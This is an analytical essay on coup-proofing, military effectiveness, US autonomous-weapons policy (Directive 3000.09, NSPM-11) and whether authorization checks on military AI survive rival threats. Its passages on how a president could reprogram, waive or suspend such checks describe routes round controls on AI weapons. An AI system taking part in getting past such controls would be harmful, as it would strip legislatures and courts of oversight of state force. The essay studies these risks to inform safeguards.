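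The South's 1st Division worked differently from the rest of its army. It operated near the border with the North, too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup. Thieu gave it a skilled commander, Ngo Quang Truong, who chose his battalion commanders for their records and trained them realistically. *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge, 2011) found the division almost indistinguishable from North Vietnamese units when it fought at Hue in 1968, in Laos in 1971 and against the North's Easter Offensive of 1972. Weaker nationalism and a lack of communist discipline therefore make it hard to explain why the rest of the South's army fought worse, since the 1st Division had the same disadvantages. The comparison is imperfect because Truong had also shown his loyalty by putting down a protest movement, and Talmadge acknowledges that the division's failure to fight better in 1975 counts against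 her theory.

Distance from the capital may matter in other armies too. *Capital gains* (2026) argues that it affects how well government troops fight, and that this effect changes as a ruler relies more on rival forces.

The Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88 offers a comparison over time. Iran had three times Iraq's population, while Iraq had more and better weapons and stronger allies. Both governments distrusted their armies. Iranian units that the Americans had trained before the revolution fought noticeably better in the first battles, but Iran's new leaders credited their own revolutionary forces and sidelined the regular army. From about 1982 to 1986 neither side could win.

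Saddam Hussein then changed the rules for his Republican Guard but not for the rest of the army. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes this to a change in how Saddam perceived the threats he faced. Quinlivan describes a meeting in March 1987 at which Iraq's leaders discussed the possibility of defeat. They expanded the Guard to 28 brigades, far too many to fill from Saddam's own circle, so the regime transferred competent officers to it and drafted college students. The improved Guard helped win the quick victories that ended the war in 1988. Better organization was not the only reason for those victories, because Iraq's leaders had also decided at the March meeting to escalate the use of gas.

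These two wars are also the main evidence in Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army*, which argues that authoritarian regimes under serious threat of a coup tend to waste their military power. Regimes that face no such threat but have ambitions abroad are likely to adopt practices people often associate with democracies.

### What the statistical studies measure

Researchers have looked for the same effect statistically across many wars. In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) found that the more a country coup-proofed its army relative to its opponent, the worse its army fought. They argue that coup-proofing damages soldiers' leadership and initiative and makes units harder to coordinate.

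Their measure of coup-proofing is the "effective number" of a state's ground forces, adapted from the way political scientists count parties. To calculate it, they square each force's share of the troops, add the squares, and divide 1 by the total. A state with a single army scores 1. If an army has 80% of the troops and a presidential guard has 20%, the score is 1/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5. A state with two forces of equal size scores 2.

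This measure covers parallel forces but not promotions, training or fear of reporting bad news. States with high scores also tend to be those most at risk of a coup. That suggests the measure is valid, but it also makes the effect of coup-proofing harder to isolate, because an unstable state may fight badly for other reasons.

Vipin Narang and Talmadge studied a broader set of "civil-military pathologies", or dysfunctional relations between armed forces and the government or population. They argue that these pathologies are a key factor in success in war, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*. In her thesis, Talmadge warns against judging armies by casualties alone. An army may lose few soldiers because it fights very well, as the American army did in the 1991 Gulf War, or because it collapses as soon as the enemy attacks, as South Korea's did in 1950.

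*Recouping after Coup-Proofing* (Brown, Fariss and McMahon, 2016) tested whether rulers who coup-proof compensate for the resulting military weakness by pursuing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and by forming alliances. Worldwide data for 1970–2001 supported this prediction. Saddam, for example, feared that a larger conventional army would endanger his regime, and used chemical weapons to support the army he had. The results are only indirect evidence that coup-proofing weakens armies, because the tests concern weapons programmes and alliances rather than battles. The paper also mentions a rival explanation in which the alliance comes first, and a regime divides its army because a powerful ally makes it safe to do so. South Vietnam fits this account fairly well, since American protection reduced the pressure to build a better army.

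The studies show an effect in the same direction as the case histories. But the studies are a poor basis for estimating how much an authorization check would weaken a force of drones, because none of them covered an army whose equipment could refuse an order.

### Democracies at war

If coup-proofing weakens armies, democracies might fight better, because their leaders have less reason to coup-proof their armies. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued in 2002 that democracies win more of their wars. They attributed this mainly to elected leaders avoiding wars they expect to lose, since they could lose office after a defeat, and to democratic soldiers showing more initiative and being better led.

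Critics doubt that democracy itself helps states win wars. Michael Desch argued that the winning democracies often had other advantages, such as greater wealth or powerful allies. Alexander Downes reanalyzed Reiter and Stam's data after adding wars that ended in a draw and separating states that joined a war later from those that were attacked. He found no reliable connection between democracy and victory.

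Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, found that democracies' apparent military advantage was largely accounted for by better human capital (roughly, the skills and education of a country's people), harmonious relations between soldiers and civilians, and a Western cultural background. Pilster and Böhmelt (2012), in *Do Democracies Engage Less in Coup-Proofing?*, examined civil-military relations as one possible mechanism. On these accounts, democracies have an advantage because they have educated soldiers whom their leaders do not fear, and adding a software check would not provide that education or trust.

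Democracy is not the only way to combine political control with military strength. Reiter wrote in 2020 about leaders who escaped the trade-off between securing their power and keeping an effective army. Talmadge's thesis cites Adolf Hitler and David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, who both kept intense personal control over officers while their armies fought well. The amount of political control therefore predicts very little about how well an army fights. Control does more harm when it interferes with promotions, training, command and the flow of information.

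This partly supports the case for authorization checks. It shows that an army can be under firm control and still be strong, but not that every form of control is harmless.

### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs an army strong enough to defend him, but that army could also overthrow him. This is called the guardianship dilemma. It seems to worsen when a foreign enemy becomes more dangerous, because the ruler must then give his generals more power.

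R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev challenged that conclusion in 2015 with a mathematical model. They pointed out that officers who overthrow a ruler also inherit his war. A strong foreign enemy makes seizing power less attractive, so the threat that forces a ruler to strengthen his army can also make the army more loyal.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a coup succeeds half the time. Ruling the country is worth 10 to the officers, serving loyally is worth 3, and they get nothing if the coup fails or the country falls. A coup also disrupts the army, which makes the country less likely to survive a war.

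| Foreign threat | Chance of survival if officers are loyal | Chance of survival after a coup | Value of loyalty | Value of attempting a coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 90% | 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 |
| Strong | 80% | 40% | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 |

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, officers attempt a coup when the foreign threat is weak and stay loyal when it is strong. If the ruler strengthens the army against an enemy that his officers do not take seriously, he gives them the means to overthrow him while they see little reason not to. Disloyalty in the model comes from uncertainty about the threat rather than from the need to respond to it.

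There is some evidence, from Talmadge and Piplani's *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (2016), that the risk of a coup falls during long conflicts between states. But Talmadge's article on Vietnam explains why a ruler may still guard against a coup first, even when the foreign threat is serious. A coup is over quickly and he rarely gets a second chance, whereas even a large foreign war usually leaves time to adapt.

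These findings are compatible. A long war may make officers more loyal and persuade the ruler to trust them, but the army fights its first battles with the commanders and training it had in peacetime. Saddam changed his methods only after more than five years of war, and only for selected units. Stalin, who had purged his officers in the late 1930s, allowed better practices as Nazi Germany became the main danger to his rule. If obedient AI gave a ruler an army he could trust from the start, he would benefit most at the beginning of a war.

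### Could obedient AI replace coup-proofing?

Fully obedient AI might let a ruler guard against coups without weakening his army. Coup-proofing hurts an army because the ruler has to prevent people from acting together against him. Drones that always obeyed him could be as capable as he liked. They could train in simulation, without moving tanks near his palace. He could also send his best forces to the border instead of keeping them at home.

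AI would also free a ruler from having to find enough soldiers he trusts. Quinlivan calculated how many soldiers a ruler can recruit from a trusted group. Asad's religious community, the Alawites, made up 12% of Syria's population. Only 11.4% of Syrians were men aged 20 to 39, so even if every Alawite man of that age had served, they would have provided fewer than 14 security officers per 1,000 people. That might be enough to police a country but not to build a large field army. To fill the lower ranks of one division with about 10,000 men, a community of more than 70,000 would have to send every man in that age group. Rulers with large armies therefore have to arm people they do not trust, while a ruler with drones needs only enough trusted people to run them.

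The Wagner mutiny and China's purges suggest that a ruler would want AI that obeys only him. He would still have to trust whoever maintains its check on who is giving orders. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, then Iraq's only security chief, nearly carried out a coup despite poor organization and little political support. Iraq responded by creating more security agencies to watch the army and each other. The head of a ruler's AI command could be in Kzar's position but control far more force.

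A ruler can't fully trust relatives either. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that his brother Rifaat wanted to replace him. Rifaat had four brigades, the largest force in Damascus, and Asad had to bring in other units to block him. A ruler who remembered such cases might divide his drones among several commanders and keep their systems separate. He would then again have parallel forces that are hard to coordinate in a war.

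A ruler who used AI mainly to prevent coups would probably station his first obedient drones near the capital rather than at the front. When Syria acquired T-72 tanks, it sent them first to the forces around Damascus, and front-line units later received older T-62s from other divisions. Human officers would still command most of the ruler's army, and they might attempt a coup before the drones made one impossible. A loyal guard may not deter them. Talmadge cites research by Erica De Bruin, who found that counterweights to the army make coups less likely to succeed but do not reduce the number of attempts.

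It is still reasonable to expect that AI would eventually restore some of the strength that coup-proofing takes away. A few dozen engineers are easier to watch than hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and a ruler who no longer feared his infantry officers could safely promote good ones. But this is an inference from human armies, and it doesn't show how much strength AI would restore or how soon.

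Even a large recovery would not be a cost of the democracy's own checks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a democracy and an autocracy could each produce 100 units of fighting power from their resources. The democracy actually produces 90, while coup-proofing holds the autocracy to 60. AI then lets the autocrat relax, and he reaches 80. If authorization checks cost the democracy 3 units, it falls to 87:

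| | Democracy | Autocracy | Democracy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| The autocrat uses AI that obeys him, and the democracy has no checks | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| The autocrat uses AI that obeys him, and the democracy has checks | 87 | 80 | 7 |

The democracy's lead shrinks by 23 units, 20 of which come from the autocratic rival's recovery. If the democracy removed its checks and chose obedient AI, it would regain only the other 3. It has little or no coup-proofing to give up, so it cannot copy the rival's gain.

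Losing those 3 units could still matter more than it did before, because the same loss is more likely to change who wins a closer contest. If the checks reduced fighting power by 12 units instead of 3, the democracy would fall to 78 and be the weaker side. The prospect that AI will replace coup-proofing is therefore a reason to design checks that sacrifice little fighting power and to reject those that sacrifice a lot, but not to reject all checks.

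### Checks on orders and accountable institutions

Accountable armies have a good record, but it is weaker evidence for authorization checks because the two work differently. Much of a democracy's control over its army operates away from the battlefield. A legislature votes on funding and sometimes on wars, courts can try soldiers afterwards, and voters can remove a leader who loses. Soldiers always have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, but they rarely have to act on it. An authorization check, by contrast, runs automatically on every order within its scope.

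How much this matters depends on where the check intervenes. Talmadge describes effective armies as giving field commanders considerable authority within a single chain of command, where no two people give the same soldiers different orders. A check that required a second official to approve each attack would take away some of that authority and resemble the system in South Vietnam, where commanders often received orders from several military and civilian authorities. The check would have a more respectable motive, but waiting for permission would slow units just as much.

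| Coup-proofing practice | AI that obeys only the ruler | AI that checks authorization in a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel forces | He needs fewer human guards but may divide control of the AI among rivals | The check does not require them |
| Promotion for loyalty | It remains tempting for the people who run the AI | Promotion can still depend on merit |
| Restricted training | Software can practise without moving troops | Software can practise without moving troops |
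| Centralized command | It continues if orders have to come from him | It returns if tactical orders need a second approval |
| Filtered information | Sensors do not fear him, but officers still do | The check gives officers no new reason to hide bad news |

The research on coup-proofing gives no reason to expect a domestic-use check to cause the same damage. Once the AI has identified a mission as foreign, the check does not limit the field commander's authority, and it does not affect whom the army promotes or how it trains. It would still face the problems that any such check has with misread missions, cyber operations and attacks on home soil.

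A conduct check is closer to centralized command, especially if it sends uncertain cases to headquarters. The history of accountable armies is less reassuring here, because those armies mostly left decisions about conduct to people on the spot. The comparison doesn't cover a war-initiation check, which applies before the fighting starts. If Reiter and Stam are right that democracies do well partly because they choose their wars carefully, requiring a legislature's approval might help a state avoid a war it would lose, though Downes's results are a reason not to count on that.

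Authorization checks alone would not give a state the other strengths of an accountable army. A dictator who installed them would still have officers afraid to report a defeat. A democracy that rejected them would not immediately start promoting incompetent generals, but its army could weaken over time. Talmadge expects rulers who came to power in a coup to be especially afraid of another. A president who used obedient AI to stay in office would have similar reasons to fear anyone else who could control it, and might start to choose the army's commanders and engineers for their loyalty. A seizure of power at home could therefore weaken the state abroad, and the adoption condition should include this military damage among the losses from a seizure.

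## United States autonomous weapons policy as a case of unilateral restraint

Human armies are an indirect guide to how checks on AI would work, but the United States also has a written policy on machines. Since 2012, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 has set conditions for weapons that choose their own targets, although no treaty obliges Russia or China to do the same. The directive's record doesn't clearly show whether a state can adopt authorization checks alone, partly because the directive restrained less than its reputation suggests. A policy that held American forces back and then collapsed would support the objection about rivals, while one that lasted without doing harm would suggest that a state can adopt the checks alone.

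### What the directive requires

The first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons systems, dated November 21, 2012, covered any weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. It was meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. In the official news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that its core had not changed. The main change reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) is a working group to help senior officials review such weapons.

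The central rule of the Department of Defense's reissued directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. An officer can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where to release a weapon, how long it can operate and what it can attack. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the area and time the commander intended, it must stop or get more input from an operator.

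An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers verify, among other things, that testing covers realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures and that lawyers have examined the weapon. A new version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially from those already approved.

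Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review because they attack only what an operator has selected. A weapon sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks that the operator picked out is exempt, but one sent to find and attack any tank of a certain model needs the review. Weapons that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attack are exempt if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets. The same goes for weapons that protect drones, and for non-lethal means such as jamming when the target is equipment. A weapon that selects and attacks people on its own therefore needs the review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it for "urgent military need". AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* contains notification requirements that lawmakers have drafted for such waivers.

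The directive does not ban any category of autonomous weapon. It also does not cover cyber weapons or software that is not part of a weapon, which excludes much of what American forces did with AI in 2026. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. That rate doesn't prove that anyone approved targets carelessly, since many people can examine targets at the same time. But under the directive, a chatbot that proposes targets to an analyst does not need the senior review that a drone would need before attacking the same targets by itself.

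### Autonomy and obedience

The directive is meant to make weapons do what their commanders intend, so a weapon that meets its standards is, in this respect, more obedient. It defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including excessive harm to bystanders. If the defeated president in the imaginary republic ordered drones to fire on parliament and they hit it accurately, the attack would count as intended.

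| Requirement | Who applies it | Effect on the defeated president's order |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment over force | Commanders and operators | Stops it only if one of them refuses |
| Senior review | Officials who serve under the president | May keep a weapon out of service, but does not examine orders |
| Legal review | Pentagon lawyers | Covers the weapon, not a particular use of it |
| Protection against "unauthorized parties" | The weapon's hardware and software | None, if he uses his own credentials |

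The last requirement is the closest to an authorization check. Designers must protect the weapon against tampering and intrusion, in proportion to the harm an outsider could do with it. That would help stop a foreign hacker or a thief, but fully obedient AI needs the same protection.

The rule about changed missions could work as a weak check on domestic use. It would require a new review before drones approved to hunt tanks abroad could patrol the capital autonomously. But the president could replace reluctant reviewers, and the deputy secretary could grant a waiver. The president could also have loyal operators select the targets, in which case the drones would count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review.

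Another requirement would make authorization checks easier to remove. Before a weapon is fielded, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible protection against errors, but a president who regards a refusal as an error could have the weapon reprogrammed to stop refusing.

### The targeting doctrine and Memorandum 11

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the procedures American forces use to decide what to attack, without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on the future. A person currently initiates actions, but the chapter envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force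 to adopt completely autonomous systems". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

This is a forecast, and it doesn't conflict with the 2023 directive, which already allowed both kinds of system after a review. The reason given matters more. The doctrine treats adversaries' progress as a possible reason to take people out of the decision, much as the objection from rivals treats obedient AI abroad as a reason to have it at home.

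Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may accurately describe practice. Another official told NOTUS that the department maintains this policy in Directive 3000.09. But the directive does not require a human in the loop, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without one.

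The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 (NSPM-11) replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25, which set up governance frameworks for AI in national security, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war (the administration's current title for the secretary of defense) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of the directive every year.

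The deadline for the update was September 3. By early December, no public text had appeared, nor had any report that the Pentagon had issued one. The Pentagon may have issued an update without disclosing it, as it did when it approved the April doctrine. Until a text appears, nobody outside the government can tell whether the senior review or the rule on human judgment is still in place.

### Does the memorandum require AI to check authority?

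The memorandum indicates that the update should result in AI that respects the chain of command. It defines this chain as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which people exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective".

Those words could be the basis for an authorization check. AI that respected a chain of command defined this way would have to check whether the sender of an order was properly designated, which would rule out a mutinous colonel. It might also have to consider whether the objective was lawful. If a president ordered it to seize an election commission, the people passing on the order would not be pursuing a lawful objective, so by definition they would not form a chain of command for the AI to respect.

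That reading depends heavily on the word "lawful." It is more natural to read the memorandum as a demand that AI leave decisions to the officers entitled to make them. "Lawful objective" describes what a chain of command is for, and defining a court as a body that administers justice does not likewise invite people to ignore any court that decides a case wrongly. The memorandum does not instruct anyone to build AI that tests each order, and it names nobody outside the executive who would decide what is lawful.

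The other definitions fit this more modest reading. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives", but the memorandum does not specify who sets them. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Both are compatible with an authorization check, because engineers could steer a model towards refusing any domestic order that lacked a confirmed declaration. They could also undo that change, and under the memorandum no court or legislature would have a say.

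The passage on assurance better supports a duty on the AI itself, because it requires AI systems to operate in accordance with applicable laws. Taken literally, this applies to the machines as well as their users, so drones that attacked a parliament would breach it even if their operators were following orders. But an agency could also comply by training its staff and consulting its lawyers, and the rest of the memorandum supports that reading, since it holds commanders and heads of agencies responsible for protecting civil liberties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* likewise notes that accountability lies within the military chain of command and not with external regulators. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS said more bluntly that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command,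 "not within the software itself".

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum refers to accountability under the "Constitutional chain of command". "Constitutional" could be read to include Congress, which has the power to declare war, but the Constitution also makes the president commander in chief. A defence ministry could comply with the memorandum either by installing authorization checks or by using AI that rejects orders from outsiders and carries out whatever the president commands.

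### Restraint or quality control

Whether the directive is an example of restraint depends on what the Pentagon gave up by adopting it. In *Autonomous Weapon Policy Receives Much Needed Update*, Miles regards the 2023 version as evidence that American policymakers are committed to "responsible constraints". Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona also values it as a limit. A week after the memorandum, he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn that a hasty update could shorten testing or reduce human judgment over the use of force (Gallego 2026). He stressed the danger to American troops and allies in the letter, and in his interview with NOTUS he also worried that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it easier to go to war.

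Others see the directive mainly as quality control. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had the task of updating it in 2022, told NOTUS that possible changes don't worry him as much because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability. The Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, also wants confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", which an army would want whatever its rivals did.

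The directive's text supports reading it as quality control rather than restraint. It states that reducing failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". This focus on quality control also makes the directive a poor precedent for AI that checks authorization. Testing drones takes time but gives an army better drones, whereas a check against its own president adds very little fighting power, apart from some extra protection against thieves. The Pentagon's willingness to keep testing rules for over a decade is therefore little evidence of whether it would keep a check on the president.

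Critics who consider the safeguards too weak point to different gaps. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York thinks the law is not keeping up with the technology and that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". The privacy organization EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants the definitions updated because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The definitions matter because a programme that classifies its drone as semi-autonomous avoids the senior review.

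Some evidence also suggests that Pentagon staff follow nonbinding rules unevenly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the 10 said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's 2021 responsible-AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. The office that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its 10 posts. Because the tenets come from a nonbinding memo and some projects were at an early stage, the survey doesn't prove that anyone broke the directive. It does suggest that a government wanting authorization checks would need more than a statement of principles and a small office.

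### What the policy cost

Memorandum 11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, but it does not name a weapon that Directive 3000.09 delayed. Most of the evidence about American drones points to procurement as the cause of delay. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported immense technological and personnel challenges in developing and buying them.

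Three years later, the complaint was still about procurement. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. It was meant to deal with an acquisition system that had fallen behind the technology, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the planning memo of November 30 and lists milestones for robotics careers, powers to buy equipment and the choice of a commander, but none for the rules on autonomy.

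A memo on defences against drones, issued in October, looks like even better evidence. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson who complained of "a slow-moving bureaucracy". The department's own release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, names four barriers:

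- permission to operate new systems
- access to radio frequencies
- weapons safety reviews
- legal reviews

The senior review is not among them. But many counter-drone weapons are exempt from that review because they fire only at equipment and under an operator's supervision, so it could hardly have delayed them. The memo shortens legal review to about 10 days. Directive 3000.09 also requires legal review, although other Pentagon rules require it too.

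Some harm to weapons development would leave no record. A company might never propose a weapon that needed six approvals from four officials, especially if it could not tell whether the Pentagon would classify the weapon as autonomous. The directive probably did little harm, but the evidence can't show that it did none.

Even if the senior review caused little military disadvantage, that would be only weak evidence about authorization checks, because the review happens long before a battle and a check operates during one. The closest parallel is the rule that a weapon must stop or ask for input if it can't complete an attack within its limits. Under this rule, an enemy who jams the radio link can end some attacks that the commander would have wanted to continue. The Pentagon accepted that loss because the alternative was a weapon that kept fighting outside the area its commander had chosen.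 A check that sends uncertain orders back for confirmation would fail under jamming in the same way, so it would be useful to know how often jamming ends such attacks in war.

### Whether rivals reciprocated

Neither rival's public position matched the policy. China proposed only a very narrow ban, and Russia wanted each state to set its own rules. But this is a weak test of reciprocity, because the directive offers rivals nothing in exchange for similar rules, and the United States did not give up any class of weapon that they could have given up in return.

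By September 2026 the United States was resisting international rules that resembled its own. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report, the American and Russian delegations at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva secured the removal of a requirement that a person verify a target identified by AI before an attack. They also had the words "predictably" and "reliably" removed. Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a longer Ukrainian account, attributes these details to three unnamed people familiar with the closed sessions.

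The requirement to verify targets would have gone further than Directive 3000.09, but the word "reliably" would not have, since reliability is already one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and Memorandum 11 also requires it. A government may hold itself to a standard and still refuse to make it a binding obligation to others. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, quoted in the same account, expects weak international rules to lead to more civilian casualties and less accountability.

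### How long it lasted

Directive 3000.09 remained in force through three changes of president before Trump ordered the update, more than 13 years after the first version. National Security Memorandum 25 lasted less than two years. The directive had no better legal protection, because the executive wrote both and could rewrite both. It may have survived so long because it demanded little that commanders did not already want. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned its clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to using AI in war.

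Congress could make some of these limits harder to remove. A Senate committee passed rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports to Congress on incidents. It would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, a phrase as vague in the bill as in the directive. It would also forbid the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. This last ban is closer to a domestic-use check than anything in Directive 3000.09, although it restricts the people who use the AI and does not require the AI to refuse.

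The bill had not become law by mid-November. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July and that committee staff were still negotiating with the House. If the two chambers do not enact a compromise before January 3, 2027, the bill will expire and the new Democratic majorities will start again.

Autonomous Warfare Command also depends on Congress, at least in principle, because creating a combatant command requires legislation. The Senate bill would authorize a similar body, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support is doubtful. Vincent reports that, under the planning memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if the legislation does not pass, and the command is due to begin operating by October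 1, 2027. If the secretary did delegate authority, an authorization check for the command's drones would have to distinguish the powers Congress had granted from those he had passed on himself. The drones could not make that distinction if the Pentagon alone kept the register of authorized commanders.

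## How a rival's threat is used to remove checks on state power

A statute or constitutional rule is harder for the executive to remove than Directive 3000.09, but governments have got around laws and constitutions too, often by citing the threat from an enemy. In a state that already has authorization checks on its AI, a president could argue that the checks have become too dangerous to keep because rivals are fielding fully obedient AI.

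Suppose the imaginary republic has had a domestic-use check for five years when a rival fields a large force of obedient drones. The president tells parliament that enemy agents may attack from inside the country, and that hundreds of people could die during the wait for a confirmed declaration. The evidence is secret and comes from agencies that report to him. Members who vote to keep the check risk being blamed for an attack next week, while those who vote to suspend it risk only a share of the blame for an abuse that may come years later. Judges have no intelligence service of their own to test the president's claims, so they tend to defer as well. Once parliament has suspended the check, it has no obvious occasion to restore it, because the rival's drones will still be there next year.

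When a president cites a rival's threat to ask for fewer checks on state power, every step can be reasonable, and the president may be telling the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine out of ten such requests are honest. If a parliament grants ten of them, there is a 65% chance that it has helped at least one president who meant to abuse the power.

In the earlier example, the checks were worth adopting unless they raised the chance of losing a war by more than 37.5 percentage points. If four out of five leaders who planned to seize power could first get the checks suspended, that threshold would fall to 7.5 points.

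### The garrison state

In 1941 the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described what might happen if the danger never passed. In his "garrison state", the most powerful people are specialists on violence, such as soldiers and police. Bombers had exposed civilians to the same dangers as troops, so he expected whole populations to accept military direction of their work. Legislatures and elections would disappear or become ceremonies, and the rulers would have reason to keep people afraid of war. Lasswell considered this probable but not certain.

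Aaron Friedberg argued in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) that the United States went through four decades of the Cold War without becoming a garrison state. Congress rejected universal military training, taxpayers resisted higher taxes, and the government bought most of its weapons from private companies instead of making them itself. Friedberg credits widespread suspicion of central power, along with institutions that gave opponents of that power many chances to block it. He also thinks these limits helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union by leaving it with a healthier economy. This is good evidence that a state can compete with a rival without copying its methods.

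But Friedberg's argument is mostly about money, soldiers and factories. Taxpayers and the parents of conscripts notice what the government takes from them, and can object. Few people would notice if an engineer removed an authorization check from a drone. An army of drones also needs far fewer conscripts, so it might never provoke the resistance that Friedberg describes.

### Threats, emergencies and democratic decline

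In *Outside-In*, Gibler (2010) explains how a foreign threat concentrates power. When another state challenges a country's territory, the opposition has strong reasons to support the leader. The leader then uses this support to reduce the number of institutions that can block later policy changes. Gibler presents evidence that centralization is a common response to such threats, and that territorial disputes affect domestic politics differently from other conflicts. The findings may therefore apply more to a country like Poland than to the United States, whose main rival is across an ocean.

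Karreth, Tir and Gibler argue in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals* that a lasting threat encourages states to keep large land armies, which add to the leader's power at home. Obedient drones bought to match a rival could have the same effect.

Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) studied states of emergency rather than threats. Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, it found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A hypothetical yearly risk of 2% would therefore rise to 3.5%, so most emergencies would still do no lasting damage.

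Lührmann and Rooney explained their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). Their measure of democracy comes from V-Dem, a project that collects the judgments of more than 3,000 experts, who identified 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. Lührmann and Rooney compared these cases with records of declared emergencies, adjusting for differences in economic development and inequality. At that stage they found an increase of 59% instead of 75%, for the same number of countries and the same years, so the size of the effect evidently depends on how they analysed the data.

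The causation might also run the other way. A leader who already intends to weaken democracy may declare an emergency to make that easier, in which case the emergency is partly a symptom of democratic decline. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) acknowledge this by comparing emergencies to a fever, which may be a sign of serious illness and also make it worse.

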